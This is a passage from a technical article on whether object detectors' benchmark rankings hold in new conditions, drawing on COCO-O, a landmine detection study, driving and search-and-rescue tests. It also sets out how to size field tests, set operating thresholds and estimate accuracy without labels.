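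Accuracy usually fell on the new images, but by a predictable amount. Changing a model's size, training time or number of training images moved it along the same line relating accuracy on the original images to accuracy on the new ones. Miller and colleagues conclude that where such a line exists, the best model in the original conditions is also the best choice for new ones.

They also give a simple mathematical model that produces the line. Suppose there are two kinds of image, and each image is a point in d-dimensional space. The two kinds form round clouds of equal spread, centred on opposite sides of the origin. A classifier separates them with a flat boundary through the origin. Its accuracy is Φ(m), where m is the distance from a cloud's centre to the boundary, measured in units of the spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

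In the new place, the centres move closer together by a factor α, the spread grows by a factor γ, and the centres also shift in a random direction. The new value of m is then:

new m = (α/γ) × m + a term proportional to the cosine of the angle between the random shift and the direction the classifier uses

In a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any direction chosen beforehand. The cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d, or 0.01 for 10,000 dimensions, so the last term is close to zero and every classifier's m shrinks by the same factor. With α/γ = 0.7, a classifier with 95% accuracy in the original conditions falls to 87.5% and one with 90% falls to 81.5%, so the better classifier stays ahead.

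This argument assumes that the shift is unrelated to what the classifiers have learned. A model pretrained on a broader set of images may already have seen something like the new conditions, so it can land above the line. The argument also fails if the clouds change shape and not just size. Miller and colleagues tested this by adding random noise to CIFAR-10 images. R² was 0.44 with ordinary noise and 0.93 with noise that had the same pattern of variation as the images.

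Their clearest exception is Camelyon17, a collection of breast tissue images in which models look for tumours and the new images come from a hospital that supplied no training data. Among models with about 95% accuracy on images from the training hospitals, accuracy at the new hospital ranged from about 50%, no better than chance, to 95%. The spread remained after they averaged each model over ten training runs. Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases where models with higher accuracy in familiar conditions did worse in new ones, and argue that earlier studies could miss such cases because of how they selected models.

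Miller and colleagues mention concurrent work that found similar linear trends in object detection. But results for classifiers don't automatically transfer to detectors. According to Deshmukh and colleagues, the standard theory for bounding how much worse a classifier can do in new conditions assumes that its errors can be added up image by image and that its inputs don't depend on the model. But mAP depends on the ranking of all detections together, and in many detectors one part proposes the regions that a later part classifies. If the first part proposes no region around a badger in an unfamiliar wood, improving the later part can't recover it.

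### More than 100 detectors on drawings and bad weather

The largest comparison for detectors uses COCO-O, a test set that Mao, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *COCO-O*. They searched the web for combinations such as "cartoon + dog" and labelled 26,624 objects from COCO's 80 classes in 6,782 pictures. The six styles of picture are sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos, handmade objects such as toys and origami, and photographs taken in rain, snow or fog. The team then tested more than 100 detectors, most of them trained on ordinary COCO photographs.

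Scores on COCO-O rose with scores on COCO, but less than half as fast. A line fitted to 11 classic detectors has a slope of 0.45, so each extra point of mAP on COCO goes with 0.45 points on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues call a detector's distance from the line its effective robustness:

effective robustness = COCO-O mAP − 0.45 × COCO mAP

A small lead on COCO can easily disappear on COCO-O. DETR scored 42.0 on COCO and Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-101 network scored 39.4. Based on that 2.6-point difference, DETR would be expected to lead by only 1.2 points on COCO-O. But effective robustness, the difference between a detector's actual and expected scores on COCO-O, was −1.8 for DETR and +1.4 for Faster R-CNN, a 3.2-point advantage for Faster R-CNN. Faster R-CNN therefore scored higher on COCO-O, by 19.1 to 17.1. DETR would have needed a lead of about 7 points on COCO to match it.

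Developers can also raise the COCO score of a single detector in ways that lower its score on COCO-O. Mao and colleagues changed one part of Faster R-CNN at a time:

| Change to Faster R-CNN | COCO mAP | COCO-O mAP |
|---|---|---|
| None (ResNet-50) | 37.4 | 16.4 |
| A different way of combining image features (NAS-FPN) | 38.0 | 15.1 |
| Pretraining without labels (SwAV) | 38.6 | 15.5 |
| A larger image-processing network (ResNet-101) | 39.4 | 19.1 |
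| A three-stage detection step (Cascade) | 40.3 | 18.2 |
| A newer image-processing network (PVTv2-B2) | 45.6 | 24.9 |

Replacing the network that processes the image improved effective robustness the most, by up to 4.7 points. The best change to the later parts of the detector raised it by only about 1 point, and NAS-FPN lowered it by 1.6. Training for longer raised the COCO score without making the detector more robust.

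How well the order carries over can be measured with a rank correlation. It is 1 if two rankings agree completely, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. For n detectors, where d is the difference between a detector's two ranks:

rank correlation = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) / (n × (n² − 1))

Mao and colleagues list COCO and COCO-O scores for 53 leading detectors, from SSD at 29.5 on COCO to EVA at 64.2. They don't calculate a rank correlation between the two scores, but their figures give one of about 0.91. No detector that led another by ten points or more on COCO scored below it on COCO-O.

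The order is much less reliable among detectors with similar scores. For the 14 detectors between 49.3 and 52.2 on COCO, the rank correlation is about 0.41. One of them, a Cascade Mask R-CNN, scored 51.9 on COCO and 25.5 on COCO-O, while another, GLIP-L, scored 51.4 and 48.0. GLIP-L also scored higher on COCO-O than GRiT, which had led it by nine points on COCO.

GLIP-L was trained on COCO and a large collection of images with text. Mao and colleagues warn that models with so much extra training data may already have been trained on pictures like those in COCO-O. If so, the detector can still be useful, but its COCO-O score doesn't show how well it would do on unfamiliar kinds of images.

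### The line in 2025 and 2026

The 2023 line no longer fits the best detectors at all. *DINOv3* lists four detectors that use very large pretrained networks:

| Detector | COCO mAP | COCO-O mAP | Effective robustness |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 with Plain-DETR | 65.6 | 66.4 | 36.8 |
| EVA-02 with Co-DETR | 65.4 | 63.7 | 34.3 |
| PEspatial with DETA | 65.3 | 64.0 | 34.7 |
| EVA-02 with Cascade | 64.1 | 63.6 | 34.7 |

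The line predicts a COCO-O score of about 29.5 for a detector that scores 65.6 on COCO. DINOv3's detector scored more than twice that, and did slightly better on COCO-O's drawings and bad-weather pictures than on COCO's ordinary photographs. This may be partly because COCO-O pictures have about four labelled objects each, while COCO's validation images have about seven.

The four detectors ranked in a fairly similar order on COCO-O, even though their COCO scores are so close. Only the middle two changed places. But the gaps between the detectors' scores changed. A lead of 0.2 points on COCO, too small to mean anything by itself, became a lead of 2.7 on COCO-O.

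Detectors of the size used on drones or cameras are still much closer to the old line. *Monte Carlo Stochastic Depth for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning* (2026) tested three detectors on COCO and on each style in COCO-O, after modifying them to estimate their own uncertainty. In one of the three modified versions, YOLOv8x scored 49.9 on COCO and RT-DETRx scored 44.9. Averaged over the six COCO-O styles, they scored 27.1 and 27.6, so RT-DETRx went from five points behind to half a point ahead. The line predicts 22.5 and 20.2. RT-DETRx was better on paintings and cartoons, and YOLOv8x was better in bad weather and on tattoos.

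COCO-O changes what is in the picture or how an artist drew it. When only image quality changes, detectors seem to get worse in similar ways. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) added artificial corruption to COCO photographs and found that YOLOv9, YOLOv10, YOLOv11 and RT-DETR declined similarly as the corruption grew more severe. Mao and colleagues likewise found that scores on artificially corrupted images followed COCO scores more closely than COCO-O scores did.

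### Thirty-five detectors looking for mines

COCO-O tests general ability, partly on images such as tattoos that nobody plans to use a detector on. The landmine images are closer to what a buyer would use a detector for. Lekhak and colleagues trained 35 detectors from nine families on their relabelled Italian images, then tested them in Italy and in the United States. All but one family started from weights or parts pretrained on COCO, and the same code scored every detector.

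YOLOv12-Small ranked first in Italy with an mAP@50 of 0.908, but fell to 0.470 in the United States. RF-DETR-Large ranked 18th in Italy with 0.880, but first in the United States with 0.799. Its score on the stricter mAP@50:95 fell only slightly, from 0.631 to 0.623.

The table shows the detector from each family with the highest score in Italy:

| Detector | mAP@50, Italy | Rank, Italy | mAP@50, US | Rank, US |
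|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Small | 0.908 | 1 | 0.470 | 7 |
| YOLO11-Large | 0.906 | 2 | 0.529 | 3 |
| YOLO26-XLarge | 0.902 | 3 | 0.477 | 6 |
| YOLO-Worldv2-Medium | 0.895 | 4 | 0.486 | 4.5 |
| YOLOv8-Medium | 0.888 | 5 | 0.486 | 4.5 |
| RF-DETR-Large | 0.880 | 6 | 0.799 | 1 |
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-101 | 0.865 | 7 | 0.746 | 2 |
| RT-DETR-Large | 0.809 | 8 | 0.222 | 9 |
| D-FINE-Nano | 0.788 | 9 | 0.295 | 8 |

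The squared differences in rank add up to 98.5, so the rank correlation is 1 − 6 × 98.5/720, or about 0.18. For all 35 detectors it is about 0.26. These and the other rank correlations here are calculated from the published scores, not taken from the paper. Nine detectors are too few to show that the two rankings are unrelated, since a sample that small could easily give 0.18 by chance even if the link were moderately strong. But they do show that a team could make a serious mistake by trusting the Italian ranking.

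The detector with the highest score in Italy scored 0.470 in the United States. The average of all 35 detectors there was 0.453, so picking the Italian leader would have been barely better than picking at random. A shortlist of the nine highest scorers in Italy would not have helped much, because all nine are YOLO models and the best of them reached 0.529 in the United States. A shortlist of nine with one detector from each family would have included RF-DETR-Large.

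The Italian scores are a better guide among detectors of similar design. For the 20 models from YOLOv8, YOLO11, YOLOv12 and YOLO26, the rank correlation is about 0.60.

Lekhak and colleagues did not test why RF-DETR and Faster R-CNN kept more of their scores. RF-DETR's image-processing network comes from DINOv2, an earlier version of DINOv3, and learned from a very large set of unlabelled images. That fits the pattern on COCO-O, but it can't explain Faster R-CNN's result, because its network is older and was trained much less extensively. Faster R-CNN received larger images than the others, which might help with small mines, but RF-DETR received the smallest images and still came first.

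The detectors that held up best were also slow. RF-DETR-Large processed 22 images a second on the test hardware, compared with 401 for YOLOv12-Small. A team processing video on board a small robot may not be able to use RF-DETR-Large.

### Why the order holds in some tests and not in others

The range of scores in the original conditions explains much of the difference between these results. The 53 detectors in the COCO-O list span almost 35 points on COCO, and many of them came out years apart, so even a weak link between COCO and COCO-O scores is enough to keep SSD behind EVA. Of the 35 mine detectors, 21 were within 3 points of the best in Italy, yet those 21 ranged from 0.315 to 0.799 in the United States. Buyers usually choose among detectors with similar scores, as in the mine comparison, because they have already discarded the obviously worse ones.

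Range is only part of the explanation. In Italy, YOLO26-Large led D-FINE-Medium by 14.6 points, but in the United States it trailed by 2.7. A ten-point lead was enough to stay ahead in the COCO-O list, but it clearly isn't enough everywhere.

The kind of change matters too. Three detector designs appear both in the mine study and among the modified detectors tested on COCO-O. This is the share of mAP@50:95 that each lost:

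| Detector | COCO to COCO-O | Italy to the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 61% | 11% |
| YOLOv8-XLarge | 46% | 49% |
| RT-DETR-XLarge | 39% | 75% |

The three designs rank in opposite orders in the two studies, and the design that lost the least on drawings lost the most on mines in new terrain. The comparison covers only three designs, and the two studies trained their detectors differently, but the result is evidence against treating robustness as a fixed property that a buyer can look up. High effective robustness on COCO-O shows that a detector copes with changes of style, but it is weak evidence of how the detector will cope with another country's soil and vegetation.

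Testing at one new site also covers only one of many possible changes. In Miller's mathematical model, the random shift barely affects any classifier because the space has so many dimensions. But a real new site may change a few things, such as the colour of the ground, that some detectors rely on heavily and others don't. Another American field might favour a different detector, so Lekhak and colleagues call for tests in several new places.

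The way testers choose the new images can also affect which detector scores higher. In *Natural Adversarial Objects*, Lau, Kim and colleagues (2021) collected 7,934 ordinary photographs on which the detector EfficientDet-D7 had made a confident mistake, such as calling a shark an aeroplane. EfficientDet-D7 scored 53.4 on COCO and 13.6 on these photographs. Mask R-CNN scored lower on COCO, at 37.9, but higher on these photographs, at 15.2.

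That comparison is unfair to EfficientDet-D7, because Lau and colleagues chose the photographs based on its errors, not Mask R-CNN's. Much of the reversal also comes from objects outside COCO's 80 classes, such as the shark. When they stopped counting detections of those objects as false positives, EfficientDet-D7 led Mask R-CNN again, by 26.6 to 24.6. The same change raised the rank correlation with COCO across the seven detectors they tested from about 0.32 to about 0.79. The lower correlation is the relevant one for users whose cameras see many objects outside the detector's training classes.

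### Similar scores, different errors

Even if the order of mAP did carry over, it might not be the order a user cares about. Lekhak and colleagues chose each detector's operating threshold by its best F1 on Italian validation images, then measured precision and recall in the United States at that threshold, much as a survey team would have to. The last column is calculated from their precision and recall:

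| Detector | mAP@50, US | Precision | Recall | False positives per 100 labelled mines, roughly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv12-Medium | 0.519 | 0.744 | 0.347 | 12 |
| YOLO11-Small | 0.494 | 0.490 | 0.419 | 44 |
| YOLOv8-XLarge | 0.480 | 0.441 | 0.416 | 53 |
| D-FINE-XLarge | 0.449 | 0.978 | 0.361 | 1 |

YOLOv8-XLarge's mAP is 3 points higher than D-FINE-XLarge's. At their thresholds, YOLOv8-XLarge finds about five more mines in every hundred but produces about fifty times as many false positives. An operator who has to walk to each alarm would probably prefer D-FINE-XLarge. YOLOv12-Medium has the highest mAP of the four detectors but misses the most mines.

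Some of this difference comes from the thresholds. A detector's average precision can't be higher than its recall at its lowest threshold. D-FINE-XLarge has an mAP of 0.449 and a recall of 0.361, so it must have detected more mines with scores below the threshold used to measure recall. Its confidence scores apparently fell on the American images, which made the threshold chosen in Italy too strict. A team could lower the threshold, but it would need labelled American images to know how far.

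None of the four detectors is good enough for the job, since each misses more than half the mines. RF-DETR-Large had a precision of 0.883 and a recall of 0.675 in the same test, beating all four on recall and all but D-FINE-XLarge on precision.

### From detection scores to driving

A detector is often one part of a larger system, and users care about how well the whole system performs. In a self-driving car, the detector passes its boxes to software that plans the route, so an error matters only if it changes what the car does. mAP gives the same weight to missing a parked car 80 metres away as to missing a car pulling out in front of the vehicle.

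*On Offline Evaluation of 3D Object Detection for Autonomous Driving* (Schreier, Renz and colleagues, 2023) tested how well detection scores predict driving performance. The researchers put 16 detectors, one at a time, into a complete driving system that drove through a simulated city. The detectors draw three-dimensional boxes, which give the planner each object's distance. The researchers then compared each detector's scores on a fixed set of recorded scenes with how well the car drove when using that detector.

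Average precision was a weaker guide to driving performance than the nuScenes detection score, from a widely used self-driving benchmark. Half of that score is mAP, and the other half depends on how accurately the detector estimates the position, size, direction, speed and other attributes of the objects it finds. This makes sense, because a planner can still steer into a detected car's path if it lacks information about the car's direction.

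An alternative is to score a detector by how much its errors change the planned route. Missing a distant parked car would then count for almost nothing, as it should. Schreier and colleagues nevertheless advise against relying on these scores alone. The scores also depend on the planner the tester uses, and a different planner might react differently to the same missed car.

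## Measuring reliability in the field directly

A team can measure field reliability directly instead of inferring it from mAP. The team runs the detector at its planned operating threshold on images from the sites where it will be used, and counts the missed objects and false alarms at each site.

A strong test score can't replace measuring reliability in the field. *Aerial Person Detection under Edge Constraints* (Venkat and Anjali, 2026) describes how Manzini and Murphy ran a detector on 18,759 frames from the search for a missing woman, Patricia Wu-Murad. On HERIDAL, a standard set of mountain search photographs, the detector had a precision of 78.6% and a recall of 84.0%. On the footage from the search, it produced no useful lead, missed members of the search team, and labelled bushes, rocks and branches as people.

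### What to report

A field test should report the counts behind each percentage, site by site. *SAFARI* (2026), a paper on a robot that inspects places for hazards, does this on a small scale. The robot's detector ran at a threshold of 0.12 and looked for objects that the team had placed on each mission. The intervals here are calculated from the published counts:

| Mission | Objects found | Recall | 95% interval for recall |
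|---|---|---|---|
| M03 | 8 of 8 | 100% | 68% to 100% |
| M07 | 3 of 5 | 60% | 23% to 88% |
| M10 | 3 of 4 | 75% | 30% to 95% |
| All three | 14 of 17 | 82% | 59% to 94% |

Every false positive came from one mission, M10, where the detector mistook rubble from a collapsed building for a person, but the total of 82% doesn't show this.

In one of Venkat and Anjali's tests, a drone system made 0.64 false detections per frame, or about 77 a minute at two frames a second. One rock can set off the detector in many frames in a row, so the number of separate alerts would be lower. A tester should therefore count alerts after the system has merged the repeats.

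Venkat and Anjali count a person as found if the centre of a detection falls inside the labelled box, enlarged by 1.5 pixels on each side. This rule suits a search team, which only needs to know where to look.

*Query-Composition Sensitivity of Open-Vocabulary Detectors in Under-Canopy Search and Rescue* (2026), a study of detectors that find people in forests from a text description, reports the number of false positives per image and the share of images with at least one. At a threshold of 0.25, GLIP produced about 21 false positives per image, and 100% of images had at least one.

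### How many objects and hours a test needs

Suppose a detector misses a share q of objects, and each miss is independent of the others. The chance that it finds all n objects in a test is (1 − q)ⁿ. With q = 5% and n = 59, that is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%. If a detector finds all 59 objects, a tester can therefore claim with 95% confidence that it misses fewer than 5% of objects. With 58 objects the chance is 5.1%, slightly too high for 95% confidence.

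The test has to be larger if the detector misses anything, or if the claim is stronger:

| Claim, with 95% confidence | Misses in the test | Objects needed |
|---|---|---|
| Misses fewer than 10% | 0 | 29 |
| Misses fewer than 5% | 0 | 59 |
| Misses fewer than 5% | 1 | 93 |
| Misses fewer than 5% | 2 | 124 |
| Misses fewer than 1% | 0 | 299 |
| Misses fewer than 0.1% | 0 | 2,995 |

The last row is one reason why a field trial can hardly qualify a camera-based detector to declare land free of mines.

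Most tests will include some misses, and the tester then needs an interval for recall. The Wilson interval is a standard choice. For a measured recall of r on n objects, with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is:

(r + z²/2n ± z × √(r(1 − r)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

If a detector finds 90 of 100 objects, the 95% Wilson confidence interval for its detection rate runs from about 83% to 94%. For 9 of 10 objects, the interval runs from about 60% to 98%, and for 900 of 1,000, from about 88% to 92%.

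If false alarms occur independently at a rate of r per hour, the chance of seeing none in N hours of footage is e^(−rN). This falls to 5% when rN is about 3, so N hours without a false alarm show with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/N per hour. After 100 hours without one, the upper limit is 0.03 an hour, or about five a week. To claim less than one false alarm per camera per month, a school would need about 2,160 camera-hours without any.

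Running three cameras for 30 days gives 90 camera-days of footage, as does running 90 cameras for one day. Using 90 cameras covers more corridors and entrances, while running three for 30 days covers more kinds of light and weather.

### Why whole sites should be held out

These formulas assume that each object is an independent trial, but a detector that misses a badger in one video frame will probably miss it in the next. If n frames come in groups of m, and results within a group have a correlation of ρ, the frames carry about as much information as n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ) independent ones. Ten badgers filmed for 100 frames each, with ρ = 0.9, count as about 11 independent observations instead of 1,000.

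Results for different objects at the same site are also correlated. Venkat and Anjali tested YOLO11n, a small, fast detector, on 3,091 people photographed at 15 mountain locations. At one setting, it found 45.1% of them. Treating every person as independent would give a confidence interval of about 43% to 47%. Venkat and Anjali instead resampled whole locations and got 38% to 61%, about as wide as the interval from 70 independent people would be. One location had 1,312 of the people, so the overall recall depends heavily on it.

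For the same reason, a tester should keep every image from a test site out of training. Venkat and Anjali used file names to group the frames of HIT-UAV, a public set of thermal drone images, into 39 recording blocks, and all 39 had frames in both the published training and test sets. With that split, a very small detector of their own found 32.7% of people at 0.11 false alarms per frame. When they held out whole blocks, it found 12.3% at 0.18 false alarms per frame. They regard this comparison as exploratory, since the two tests differ in more than the overlap. In the version of HERIDAL they downloaded, 66 of the 103 test images were exact copies of training images.

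### Choosing the threshold from the costs

The best operating threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. For any threshold, the expected cost is:

cost = misses × cost of a miss + false alarms × cost of a false alarm

Take the hypothetical detector with three thresholds from the discussion of rare objects, and a million images, of which 100 contain an object. The last three columns count the cost in units of one false alarm:

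| Threshold | Objects missed | False alarms | Total if a miss costs 10 | Total if a miss costs 100 | Total if a miss costs 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70 | 100 | **800** | 7,100 | 70,100 |
| Medium | 40 | 1,000 | 1,400 | **5,000** | 41,000 |
| Low | 10 | 10,000 | 10,100 | 11,000 | **20,000** |

The best threshold depends on how much worse a miss is than a false alarm. Moving from the high threshold to the medium one finds 30 more objects but adds 900 false alarms, so it is worthwhile if one miss is worse than 30 false alarms. Moving from the medium threshold to the low one finds another 30 objects but adds 9,000 false alarms, so it is worthwhile only if one miss is worse than 300 false alarms.

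The best threshold also depends on how many images contain an object. If 1,000 of the million images did, each of these steps would find 300 more objects with the same number of extra false alarms. The low threshold would then be best for a user who gives a miss a weight of 100.

If the confidence scores are well calibrated, there is a shortcut. Ignoring a detection with score s costs s × (cost of a miss) on average, and reporting it costs (1 − s) × (cost of a false alarm). Reporting is therefore cheaper whenever s is above:

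cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

If a miss were 100 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold would be 1/101, or about 0.01. The shortcut depends on how well the scores are calibrated, and calibration can get worse at a new site or when prevalence changes.

Many users can't quantify the harm a missed object causes, but they can decide how many false alarms their staff can check and use the lowest confidence threshold that stays within that limit.

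### Rechecking the threshold at each new site

A threshold that meets a budget in one place can break it in another. Venkat and Anjali gave YOLO11n a budget of 0.5 or 1.0 false alarms per frame, set the threshold at one location that they had kept out of training, and then used it unchanged at the test locations. They trained the detector twice by the same recipe:

| Budget, false alarms per frame | Training run | False alarms per frame at new locations | Recall |
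|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Earlier | 1.70 | 52.6% |
| 0.5 | Later | 0.87 | 45.1% |
| 1.0 | Earlier | 3.08 | 59.0% |
| 1.0 | Later | 1.68 | 53.1% |

The detector went over budget by a factor of 1.7 to 3.4. Venkat and Anjali then had a larger model on the ground re-score the 16 best detections in each frame. Recall rose by 8.8 points at the lower budget. The false alarm rate fell on average, but at only 6 of the 15 locations, so re-scoring did not reliably solve the problem.

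A change in image quality can also move the best threshold. Becker, Weiss and Hübner (2026), in *Detector Operating Behavior Inference via Data-Space Sampling*, ran a YOLOv10 person detector on COCO photographs degraded in 17 ways. The threshold with the best F1 was about 0.27 on the original photographs and about 0.05 on pixelated ones.

During a field test, however, the threshold should stay fixed. Vinaykumar and Kamasani warn that re-tuning it for each condition could make a detector look robust when the tester had only tuned it more aggressively. If the results show that the threshold is wrong, the team can change it, but then needs to test the new one on images it didn't use for tuning.

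### Estimating accuracy without labels

Labelling field images takes time, so researchers have looked for signs of poor performance in a detector's own output. In an early attempt, Rahman, Sünderhauf and Dayoub (*Online Monitoring of Object Detection Performance During Deployment*, 2020) trained a second network to use a detector's internal signals over ten video frames to place its mAP in one of five bands, each 0.2 wide. With Faster R-CNN as the detector, the second network chose the wrong band for 18% to 35% of the ten-frame windows in driving videos from a collection new to both networks.

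Yang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Bounding Box Stability against Feature Dropout Reflects Detector Generalization across Environments*, start from the observation that a good detector's boxes barely move when its internal calculations are disturbed. Their method has six steps:

1. Run the detector on the unlabelled images and store its boxes.
2. Run it again after setting a random share of the values in its inner layers to zero, which is called dropout. In the main test the share was 15%.
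3. Pair each box from one run with a box from the other, using the Hungarian algorithm to make the total mismatch as small as possible.
4. Average the overlap of the pairs in each image, then average over all images. The result is the box stability score.
5. Compute the same score on many labelled sets of images, where the mAP is known, and fit a straight line that converts scores to mAP.
6. Use the line to estimate the mAP on the unlabelled images.

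For step 5, Yang and colleagues took 250 images from each of ten public collections with labelled vehicles and made 50 versions of each 250-image sample by changing properties such as brightness, sharpness and rotation. They fitted the line on nine collections and tested it on the tenth, holding out each collection in turn. The mAP estimates were off by an average of 2.25 points for vehicles and 3.29 for pedestrians, who appeared in nine collections. For a detector of both, the error was 4.29 points.

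The detector's true mAP on the vehicle collections ranged only from 25.2 to 41.2. Guessing the average of the other nine collections, without looking at the images, would have been off by about 5.0 points for vehicles and 5.8 for pedestrians. Both figures are calculated from the published scores. The method therefore removes roughly half of the error for vehicles and a little less for pedestrians. It can still be seriously wrong, as on CityPersons, a set of street scenes, where the true mAP was 11.8 and the estimate was off by 6.3.

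Yang and colleagues say that the method needs about 50 images and works poorly on single images. They also warn that it may fail when mAP is close to zero, because a detector that misses nearly everything leaves no boxes to compare. This is worrying because Zlotnikov and colleagues found that detectors on unfamiliar backgrounds mostly fail by returning no box.

*Automated Model Evaluation for Object Detection via Prediction Consistency and Reliability* (Yoo, Kwon and colleagues, 2025) estimates mAP from only one run of the detector, using the overlapping candidate boxes that a detector normally deletes in its clean-up step. If a confident final box has many confident candidates around it, the detector is probably right. If an unconfident final box has candidates that are all in the same spot, the detector is probably fixed on something that isn't an object. A linear formula combines these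 two signals into the estimate. Averaged over four detectors and two ways of fitting the formula, the error was 4.61 points for vehicles and 3.57 for pedestrians, compared with 6.94 and 6.22 for box stability.

Manoharan, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Cumulative Consensus Score*, instead check whether a detector's boxes agree across altered copies of the same image. They report that the resulting score has over 90% agreement with F1 and two other measures that need labels.

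All of these methods except the last estimate mAP, so even a perfect estimate would not solve the problems of rare objects, weak classes and the choice of threshold. Becker and colleagues estimate something closer to field reliability. Their monitor, a small network, uses the detector's internal signals for one unlabelled image to predict recall, precision and false positives per image at every threshold. They trained it on photographs with the 17 kinds of degradation, for which they had measured the true curves.

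On other photographs with the same degradations, the predicted precision-recall curve was off by 0.054 on average, compared with 0.128 for always predicting the average curve. The monitor predicted false alarms less reliably. When Becker and colleagues used its predictions to set thresholds allowing at most 0.1 false positives per image, the detector exceeded that limit in about 10 of 18 conditions. After they added a safety margin, set using labelled images, the detector stayed within the limit in all 18.

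### Changes of a new kind

Most of these methods learn from labelled examples how a warning sign relates to accuracy, and that relation may not hold under changes the examples didn't include. A weed detector that has never seen maize might draw stable, confident boxes around every maize plant, and almost all of its boxes would then be wrong.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that researchers have mostly studied such estimates under strong assumptions about where a change comes from. A common assumption is that only the mix of images changes, and the correct answer for an image of a given appearance stays the same.

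Yoo and colleagues' results show how much the examples matter. They fitted both methods once on images with Yang's alterations and once on images with artificial noise, blur, snow and similar damage. The vehicle collections used for the final test stayed the same. These are the errors for one detector, RetinaNet with a ResNet-50 network, in points of mAP:

| Method | Fitted on Yang's alterations | Fitted on noise, blur and weather |
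|---|---|---|
| Box stability | 3.11 | 13.50 |
| Prediction consistency and reliability | 2.99 | 6.57 |

In the right-hand column, both methods did worse than the guess that was off by about 5 points in Yang's test.

Becker and colleagues tested for new kinds of change directly, by leaving one kind of degradation out of the monitor's training. The table gives the error of the predicted precision-recall curve:

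| Degradation left out | Monitor's error | Error of the average curve | Monitor's error when trained on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 0.085 | 0.229 | 0.062 |
| Fog | 0.098 | 0.181 | 0.054 |
| Glass blur | 0.161 | 0.099 | 0.051 |

The monitor performed fairly well on noise and fog, perhaps because it was trained on similar degradations. It did worse than the average curve on glass blur, and the user could not tell this from its output.

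Label-free methods seem to work less well on images from new places than on artificially damaged ones. *ODP-Bench* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested ten such methods on 1,444 trained classifiers and 29 new test sets, 27 of which contain images. A method counted as effective if its ranking of the models had a rank correlation above 0.7 with the true ranking. Nine of the ten were effective on artificially damaged small photographs, but none was effective on either camera-trap collection, iWildCam or TerraInc, where the test images came from cameras that had supplied no training images. These results are for classifiers, and the methods may not work any better on detectors.

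Label-free estimates are still useful for deciding which images to label first. If box stability drops at one camera out of fifty, the team should start with images from that camera.

### What the FDA asks for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) oversees software that marks possible abnormalities on medical scans for a doctor to check. According to *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), the FDA's guidance for manufacturers, the rules for one class of these products require a test showing that the software improves the doctor's performance on the kind of patients it is meant for, so a good score for the software alone is not enough.

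The same rules require "appropriate diagnostic accuracy measures" but do not specify which ones. They also require enough test cases to give a confidence interval for each important group, including groups defined by how the images were taken. This amounts to reporting results separately for each hospital and scanner.

The guidance lists a field test under real clinical conditions as one possible study design, but notes that such a test may be impractical if the disease is so rare that the study would need too many patients. A companion document, FDA's *Computer-Assisted Detection Devices Applied to Radiology Images and Radiology Device Data* (2022), recommends that manufacturers separately describe how false positive and false negative marks affect patients. Neither document is binding.

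The published results of approved products look much like the measurements described here. RAPS's *From X-Rays to AI*, a handbook from a professional society for regulatory specialists, lists a program that flags chest X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung. In a test on 619 X-rays, 139 of which showed the condition, it flagged 94.2% of the positive ones (interval 89.9% to 97.8%) and left 90.8% of the negative ones unflagged (interval 88.1% to 93.1%). A hospital can calculate from these two rates that if one X-ray in 100 showed a collapsed lung, about one alert in 11 would be true.

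### The cost of field labels

The most practical objection to field tests is the amount of work they take. If one image in 10,000 contains the object, a team would have to look through about 590,000 images to find the 59 objects it needs to support a modest claim about misses.

Counting false alarms takes much less work, because people only have to check what the detector flags. If they know the footage is empty, as it might be in a school that has been searched and locked for the holidays, every alert is a false alarm and nobody has to label anything. Venkat and Anjali plan to test whether they can use such footage to set the detector's threshold at a new site.

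Measuring recall takes the most work, because someone has to know about the objects that the detector missed. A team can solve this by placing the objects itself. Venkat and Anjali describe a drone, built by Schedl, Kurmi and Bimber, that used thermal images to look for people hidden in forests. It found 38 of 42 people in 17 field experiments, with one false alert. The 95% confidence interval for recall is about 78% to 96%, if each person is treated as an independent trial.

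Objects placed for a field test have to be as hard to find as real ones. Venkat and Anjali flew a drone at 117 metres over a person in red walking on bright gravel, and YOLO11n included the walker among its 16 highest-scoring detections in up to 92% of frames. When the drone flew at 60 metres or higher over a person in ordinary clothes who kept still, YOLO11n included that person in at most 7.5% of samples. A team that tested only with the walker would have expected the detector to find most people, including an injured hiker lying still.

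### What one site can show

A second objection is that a field test at one site has the same flaw as a benchmark, since it also comes from one set of conditions. This is correct, and the formula for misses shows by how much. Count each site as a trial that the detector passes if its recall and false alarm rate there are acceptable. If it passes at every site in a random sample, the tester can claim the following with 95% confidence:

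| Sites tested, all passed | Share of all sites where the detector might still fail |
|---|---|
| 1 | Up to 95% |
| 5 | Up to 45% |
| 10 | Up to 26% |
| 59 | Up to 5% |

A detector's success at one site is almost no evidence that it will work at others, however many objects the site contains. A company that sells a detector to hundreds of farms needs to test it on dozens of them, chosen at random or at least to differ in soil, crop and season.

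A farmer who will use the detector on one farm doesn't need it to work anywhere else. For that farmer, a test on 100 weeds in the farm's own fields is better evidence than any benchmark. The test has to include weeds from different fields and days, and the farmer should repeat it when the season, the crop or the camera changes.
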